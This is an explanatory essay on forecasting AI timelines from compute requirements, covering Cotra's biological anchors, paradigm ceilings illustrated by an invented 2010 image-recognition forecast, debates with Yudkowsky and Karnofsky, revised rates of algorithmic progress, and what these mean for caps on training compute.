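For a history of image recognition, the most informative choice is to publish both methods' curves of accuracy against compute, along with the accuracy gained at fixed compute. This shows how much AlexNet advanced the field without making claims about Fisher-vector systems that nobody built. If only a few runs of the older method exist, a lower bound on the multiplier is fine as long as it is always reported as "more than" that number.

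Someone estimating cost savings should measure inside the overlap range, at the accuracy they need. A company that needs only 74% accuracy is unaffected if Fisher vectors stop at 78%. The backward multiplier is also the right choice for estimating how soon people with less compute could reproduce an existing capability. For that purpose, the multiplier should include distillation, because those people can use it too if they have access to the larger model.

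Forecasters who start from an older method need the forward multiplier at the target, because they want to know how much compute that method would take to reach it. Backward and overlap measurements can't replace it. In the invented example, a forecaster who used the backward multiplier of 41 would expect the older method to reach 15% error with 41 AlexNets of compute, when it would still be at about 23%. An extrapolated range with an explicit probability that the method never reaches the target is much less convenient, but it addresses the forecaster's question.

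## What this means for forecasts that carry compute requirements across paradigms

Some long-range AI forecasts depend on the compute needed for a capability that no system has yet. The forecaster estimates how many FLOP the methods of a base year would need, lowers that figure each year to account for better algorithms, and looks for the year in which somebody could afford that much compute. If the performance of the base year's methods levels off below the target, no amount of compute would be enough, so there is no initial FLOP figure to lower.

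### How an anchors forecast works

The best-known forecast of this kind is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). It uses biological anchors, which are quantities of computation found in nature, to estimate when transformative AI (TAI) might arrive. TAI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Epoch AI splits the forecast into two questions: how much compute would training take with the architectures and algorithms of 2020, and when could somebody afford it?

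For three of her six anchors, Cotra answered the first question with

$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

F is the compute the model uses for each second of thinking at human speed. She put it at around 10^16 FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the human brain. P is the number of parameters, around 3 × 10^14. K and α come from experiments with existing networks and determine how many pieces of feedback it takes to train a model of that size. H, the effective horizon, is how many seconds of thinking go into each piece of feedback. She was least sure about H and considered anything from one second to several years plausible.

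The other anchors are based more directly on biology. For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplied the time since the first animals with neurons, about 10^16 seconds, by the combined computation of all their nervous systems, about 10^25 FLOP per second, to get 10^41 FLOP.

| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Weight | Requirement halves every | Most that algorithms can save by 2100 |
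|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2 years | 100,000-fold |
| More than any of these | no estimate | 10% | | |

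The medium-horizon requirement, for example, halves five times between 2020 and 2030, to about 10^33 FLOP. Cotra compared this requirement with the largest training run somebody could afford, which she projected from hardware prices and willingness to spend. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, *Biological Anchors*, the weighted result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

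Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the paper that defined the compute-equivalent gain, published a compute-centric model in 2023 that builds on this forecast. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, describes it as an updated version with a new term for AI that speeds up AI research. The term moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Faster research shortens the time needed to meet a finite compute requirement, but it can't make an infinite one achievable. Such a model therefore still needs a separate probability that 2020 algorithms would never reach the forecast capability, or an account of how new algorithms would.

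### The 10% that never arrives

Cotra gave about a 10% chance that 2020 algorithms would need more compute than even the evolution anchor's estimate. She thought 25% was defensible but couldn't see how anyone would defend 50% or more.

That 10% includes both the possibility of a ceiling and the possibility of slow improvement. She wrote that the requirement could exceed the long-horizon estimate because training might always get stuck in bad solutions, however large the run, or because it might work only at a scale well beyond her estimates. Only the first makes the requirement undefined. She also assumed access to whatever data and training environments the task needs, so the 10% excludes failures caused by a shortage of labels, which is one of the likelier causes of a ceiling for Fisher vectors.

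Her case for a low number was that machine learning had already matched some animal abilities, such as recognizing objects, with vastly less compute than evolution used. She added that the evolution anchor is almost twenty orders of magnitude beyond what anyone could reasonably afford in 2020, and that even experts have little basis to be confident that such a run would fail. This is fair, but it's also a reason not to be confident that the run would succeed. The evolution anchor has one advantage over the brute-force argument for image recognition, because natural selection actually produced human intelligence. But that proves only that one search process succeeded in one environment, not that training a 2020 neural network would.

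In her forecast, Cotra assumed that transformative AI won't arrive this century if the compute requirement exceeds the evolution anchor, an assumption she called somewhat conservative. It treats transformative AI that is unreachable with 2020 algorithms as unreachable before 2100, although she had separately described breakthroughs that make an impossible training problem feasible.

This assumption has a modest effect at a weight of 10%. If new methods had an even chance of succeeding in those cases by 2100, the forecast for 2100 would rise by five points. The assumption matters more for somebody who doubts the 2020 methods. Raising the weight to 25% and shrinking the others in proportion lowers the chance by 2052 from 50% to about 42%, and the chance by 2100 from almost 80% to about two-thirds. Doubts about the 2020 methods would then move the forecast date later even if a replacement were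 likely to appear soon.

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) argues against this kind of inference. It says that even if language models can never become artificial general intelligence (AGI), a forecaster still has to ask how large a paradigm change AGI would require. The landmarks it lists leading to current models include modern deep learning around 2010, the Transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and models that reason at length before answering in 2024. If AGI requires only one more step of that size, forecasters shouldn't expect it to take a century.

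### A forecaster in 2010

Image recognition shows how a forecast can go wrong when the paradigm changes. Suppose a forecaster in 2010 wants to predict when a computer will reach a top-5 error of 17.0% on that year's contest images, which AlexNet later achieved. The forecaster chooses Fisher vectors as the method. The best Fisher vector entry in that year's contest had an error of 33.6%.

The remaining inputs are invented. The entry used 10^16 FLOP, and the part of its error above some floor shrinks with compute C as C^(−0.05). The largest affordable training run is 10^17 FLOP in 2010, and that limit doubles every year. Algorithms improve 1.68-fold a year, the pace Hernandez and Brown later measured from AlexNet onward.

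| Assumed floor on Fisher-vector error | Extra compute to reach 17.0% | Requirement with 2010 methods (FLOP) | Forecast year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 830,000 times | 8 × 10^21 | 2019 |
| 5% | 35 million times | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2022 |
| 10% | 36 billion times | 3.6 × 10^26 | 2028 |
| 20% | never | none | none |

AlexNet reached this score in 2012 with about 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP. In the 5% row, two years of steady progress lower the requirement to 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is still about 260,000 times what AlexNet used. The forecaster could be right about everything to do with Fisher vectors, including that they would never reach 17.0%, and still be wrong about when a computer would first reach that score.

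A better forecast includes both routes. If P_old(Y) is the chance that somebody can afford the old method's requirement by year Y, and P_new(Y) is the chance that a different affordable method reaches the target by then, and the two are independent, the total is

$$P(Y) = P_{\text{old}}(Y) + \left(1 - P_{\text{old}}(Y)\right) P_{\text{new}}(Y)$$

Suppose the forecaster gives 40% to a ceiling above 17.0% error and 60% to the 5% row, and thinks a new method has a 5% chance of arriving each year. The total chance of reaching 17.0% error is then about 10% by 2012 and about 78% by 2022. Without the possibility of a new method, the chance by 2012 is zero.

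The 5% is the weak point because the Fisher-vector curve doesn't help to set it. The forecaster would have to estimate it from other evidence, such as how often image recognition had changed methods before or how well neural networks were recognizing handwritten digits. The number is crude, but leaving it out amounts to setting it at zero.

One of Cotra's adjustments would also have misled this forecaster if applied to later years. She reasoned that if companies could already afford enough compute for transformative AI, somebody would probably have built it. She therefore ruled out requirements below 10^23 FLOP, roughly the training compute of the game-playing system AlphaStar, and reduced the probability of requirements up to 10^27 FLOP. This reasoning is sound for the methods of the base year. In 2010 it would correctly have ruled out reaching AlexNet's accuracy with Fisher vectors on a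 couple of graphics cards, but two years later a new method reached that accuracy on the same hardware. Cotra noted that the distribution for later years could include requirements below 10^23 FLOP.

### The requirement as an upper bound

Defenders of the method have a good reply to the objection that a new paradigm will make its numbers obsolete. The compute that a capability requires in year Y is the smallest amount that any method known by then needs:

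$$C_{\text{required}}(Y) = \min_{m \in M(Y)} C_m$$

The compute requirement in year Y is the minimum of C_m over M(Y), where M(Y) is the set of methods known in year Y and C_m is the compute that method m needs. Adding a new method to the set can't raise the minimum. If the 2020 methods need 10^35 FLOP, the true requirement in 2040 is 10^35 FLOP or less, whatever researchers invent. The three finite rows for Fisher vectors are consistent with this, since they all give dates after 2012.

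Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defended the method even though he thought it very unlikely that anyone would build transformative AI by the brute-force training that Cotra's calculation describes. He valued the calculation because it suggested that by 2060 the world would be "swimming in compute", with four decades to solve the other problems. He put the chance of transformative AI at 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100, and had trouble seeing a case for less than 25% by 2060.

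The bound holds only if the base-year requirement is finite and affordable compute is enough to get the system built. Karnofsky acknowledged that both conditions could fail. Some tasks may not be learnable by any amount of trial and error, and assembling the training data and environments could take very long. A breakthrough, perhaps one inspired by neuroscience, could also make the huge training runs unnecessary, in which case the bound would still be true but far too late to be useful.

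In the "never" row, there is no upper bound, because the minimum compute over the old methods is infinite and any date is compatible with it. If "never" has a 10% chance, the upper bound holds with at most 90% probability. This is probably the best reading of Cotra's forecast, and it's still informative. But the argument that new methods can only help doesn't reduce the 10%, since it assumes that the old methods can eventually succeed.

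### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejected the approach altogether. The essay is an imagined dialogue that begins with Hans Moravec, a roboticist who projected in 1988 that computers would reach strong AI around 2010, when they would have roughly the processing power of a human brain. Yudkowsky argued that different designs use a resource in different ways. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. He saw no better reason to base a forecast on the brain's computation than on its power consumption.

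This is a strong objection to treating the anchor as an estimate of how much compute the first successful system will use. It's a weaker objection to treating the anchor as an upper bound, because an upper bound doesn't require the first system to resemble the anchor. Yudkowsky answered the upper-bound argument by saying that the design in the calculation might not work at any scale. He suspected that the architecture of GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, would hit the kind of ceiling described for image recognition, not far above GPT-3's abilities, if someone only scaled it up and trained it in the usual way.

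Karnofsky replied that something not too different from the GPT architecture seemed a strong contender, given enough compute and decades to improve it. Both men called the assumption tentative, but Karnofsky thought it was probably true and Yudkowsky thought it was probably false. So they disagreed mainly about how likely the 2020 paradigm is to have a ceiling below the target.

Yudkowsky's essay also challenges the measured rates of algorithmic progress. He argued that if algorithms had improved only about 50-fold, methods from before deep learning should match the results of 2021 when given 50 times as much compute, which he found absurd. That result is absurd, but only because it applies the number to methods from before deep learning. Hernandez and Brown's figure starts with AlexNet, so it would be a mistake to use it to calculate how much compute a 2010 method needs or to assume that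 it covers the next change of method.

Developments since 2020 have favoured Cotra on this point, though not decisively. Astral Codex Ten judges that by 2026 no paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky expected had occurred and that scaling laws had mostly held. It counts the reasoning models of 2024 as a visible bend in the trend but not as a new paradigm, which is a judgement call, like deciding whether the Fisher network was still a Fisher vector. Later systems added training on human feedback and on problems with checkable answers, so their success doesn't show that GPT-3's exact recipe would have reached the same level with more compute, and developers had no reason to test whether it would.

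Yudkowsky had a further argument that doesn't depend on who is right about the ceiling. If deep learning pays off only in the 2050s, people will spend the intervening decades looking for something better and will probably find it. If it pays off sooner, the date is earlier anyway, so the expected date falls before Cotra's median in both cases. This is the same correction as adding P_new to the 2010 forecast. Astral Codex Ten considers the reasoning basically right, although it was deep learning's own progress that moved the date earlier.

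### The later revisions

The retrospective attributes most of the error in Cotra's dates to her rate of algorithmic progress. She and Davidson had assumed that algorithms become about 30% more efficient a year. John Crox compared their inputs with newer data in 2025 and, using Epoch AI's figures, put the improvement at about 200% a year, which triples efficiency annually. Effective compute, which also includes growth in hardware and spending, then grows 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold.

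Getting from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP to 10^35 takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. When Crox put the new rates into Davidson's model, the date for AGI moved to 2030. In 2022, Cotra had already moved her own median to 2040.

Cotra said she had spent less time on this input than on any other main component. She started from Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months, or 68% a year, then assumed slower progress because a transformative task is much broader than classifying photographs. Astral Codex Ten attributes the shortfall to the easy target, since AlexNet-level accuracy leaves less room for improvement than the frontier does. That can explain only part of the gap between 30% and 200%, because Cotra's own adjustment accounts for roughly a third of it on a logarithmic scale, and Hernandez and Brown found nearly the same pace at a harder ImageNet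 target.

These revisions replace one rate with another. They don't change the treatment of a ceiling or the first step, the compute requirement with 2020 algorithms. According to the retrospective, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, criticized the original model for using fixed values instead of distributions for inputs such as algorithmic efficiency. A distribution would have allowed for both the faster rate and an occasional sudden drop.

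### A rate measured inside one paradigm

The first of two likely errors in such forecasts is applying a steady rate across a break. The 2010 forecaster makes this error by lowering the requirement 1.68-fold a year through 2012. The limits in Cotra's table have the same effect over a longer period, because they cap the total saving from algorithms by 2100 at between 100-fold and 100,000-fold. In the 5% row, the change from Fisher vectors to AlexNet alone would have exceeded all of these limits.

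A faster rate doesn't fix this. A rate of threefold a year would have put the 2010 forecast at about 2018 in the 5% row, still six years late, and would have made the forecast worse for any period without a break. Breaks need a separate term in the calculation because they are rare and vary a lot in size.

Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, gives a further reason to distrust a single rate. He estimates that core learning algorithms for language models have improved by less than 10-fold since 2018, beyond the change to the Transformer itself. That is about 30% a year, which happens to be Cotra's figure. The much higher published rates, in his view, combine this with other things:

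- Better data, including work by paid experts and the outputs of larger models.
- Engineering for particular hardware, which saves money but has a limit, since a chip can't be used at more than 100% of its capacity.
- The growing advantage of the Transformer over older designs as compute rises, which looks like continuing invention when the reference is an LSTM.

The engineering gains are easy to count twice. Suppose a company adds chips and its use of their capacity falls from 60% to 40%, until its engineers restore it to 60%. Someone at the company could call that a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. A forecaster who includes that gain and also counts all the new chips at 60% use has counted the same improvement as both algorithmic progress and added compute, and will overestimate effective compute.

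Byrnes says he's far from an expert on training language models and wrote the piece quickly, so his 10-fold figure is a rough guess. If he's about right, though, Crox's threefold rate is how fast efficiency rose while compute and data were also rising, and it could fall if they stopped rising. Byrnes also expects a later paradigm that needs very little compute to train, which would make Cotra's bound almost irrelevant, though still correct.

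### A large multiplier that depends on scale

The second error is to assume that developers can get a large historical multiplier at any scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds a total gain of less than 100-fold for models trained with little compute, whereas Ho and colleagues estimated 22,000-fold along the historical trend. A small laboratory that expected the larger gain would overestimate its own by a factor of more than 200.

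Tillman discusses the implications for forecasts in an August 2026 article for Forethought. It cites calculations that efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every 7 months, when compute grows as it actually did. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, the gain is 155-fold, a doubling about every 13 months. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, so progress since then at that scale has been much slower than the 13-month doubling suggests.

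Tillman accepts the argument that algorithms will improve slowly if compute stops growing, but also describes a reason that progress could be faster than past rates suggest. If each new level of compute makes a different set of algorithms worthwhile, past sets are a poor guide to the next one. The set that becomes available at 10^32 FLOP might be far richer than anything researchers have found so far. Scale dependence therefore makes past rates a less reliable basis for forecasts, but we can't infer from it whether those forecasts are too high or too low.

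Measurements support the downward correction, while the upward one rests largely on possibility and on analogies, such as how much more humans can do with a scaled-up primate brain. For a forecast with constant compute, a lower central rate with a wider range on both sides seems reasonable. Gains from training after the initial stage are also uncertain. Tillman thinks it likely that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers works better at larger scale, but knows of no clean measurement. Some gains even shrink as compute grows. One paper found that filtering training data helped at low compute and hurt at high compute.

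A multiplier that compares methods from two paradigms needs even more care. If somebody calculates that switching from Fisher vectors to AlexNet was equivalent to using 35 million times the compute, that number applies to one accuracy target near or beyond the older method's useful range. As with the invented curves, the multiplier depends mostly on the choice of target. It doesn't mean that the next paradigm will make today's largest training run equivalent to one 35 million times as large.

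### Caps on training runs

Governments could try to hold back dangerous systems by limiting the compute used in any one training run. One proposed international agreement, which Tillman discusses, would set the limit at 10^24 FLOP. According to its text, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, so it also proposes restricting algorithmic research, a measure it acknowledges is controversial.

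At threefold a year, ten years of research would make a 10^24 FLOP run equivalent to one 59,000 times larger with the original algorithms, or about 6 × 10^28 FLOP. If the gain at constant compute is closer to the 155-fold over eight years, the same run would be equivalent to one only about 550 times larger, or 5.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The cap would then remain much more effective than its proposers feared, and the case for restricting research would be weaker. But the slower rate was calculated at 10^18 FLOP, so it may be too low for runs a million times larger.

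Tillman reaches the opposite conclusion about plans that let compute grow while slowing algorithmic progress. One such plan, AI 2040, would raise the largest training runs from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035. If a new algorithm's advantage grows with scale, researchers would be unlikely to miss it. Even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM today, perhaps by 100-fold, compared with 1,000-fold for a good one.

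A compute cap is harder to set safely when the paradigm may change. The cap has to stay below the least compute that any method could need. A requirement calculated from current methods is an upper bound on that amount, which supports Cotra's forecast but doesn't show how low a cap must be. A regulator in 2010 who accepted the 5% row might have set a cap of 10^20 FLOP, 3,500 times below the calculated requirement, and AlexNet would have used only 1/200 of it. Tillman's reassurance about caps applies to such a case only if the new method's advantage is small at low compute, as the Transformer's was, and nobody has measured whether this was true of AlexNet.
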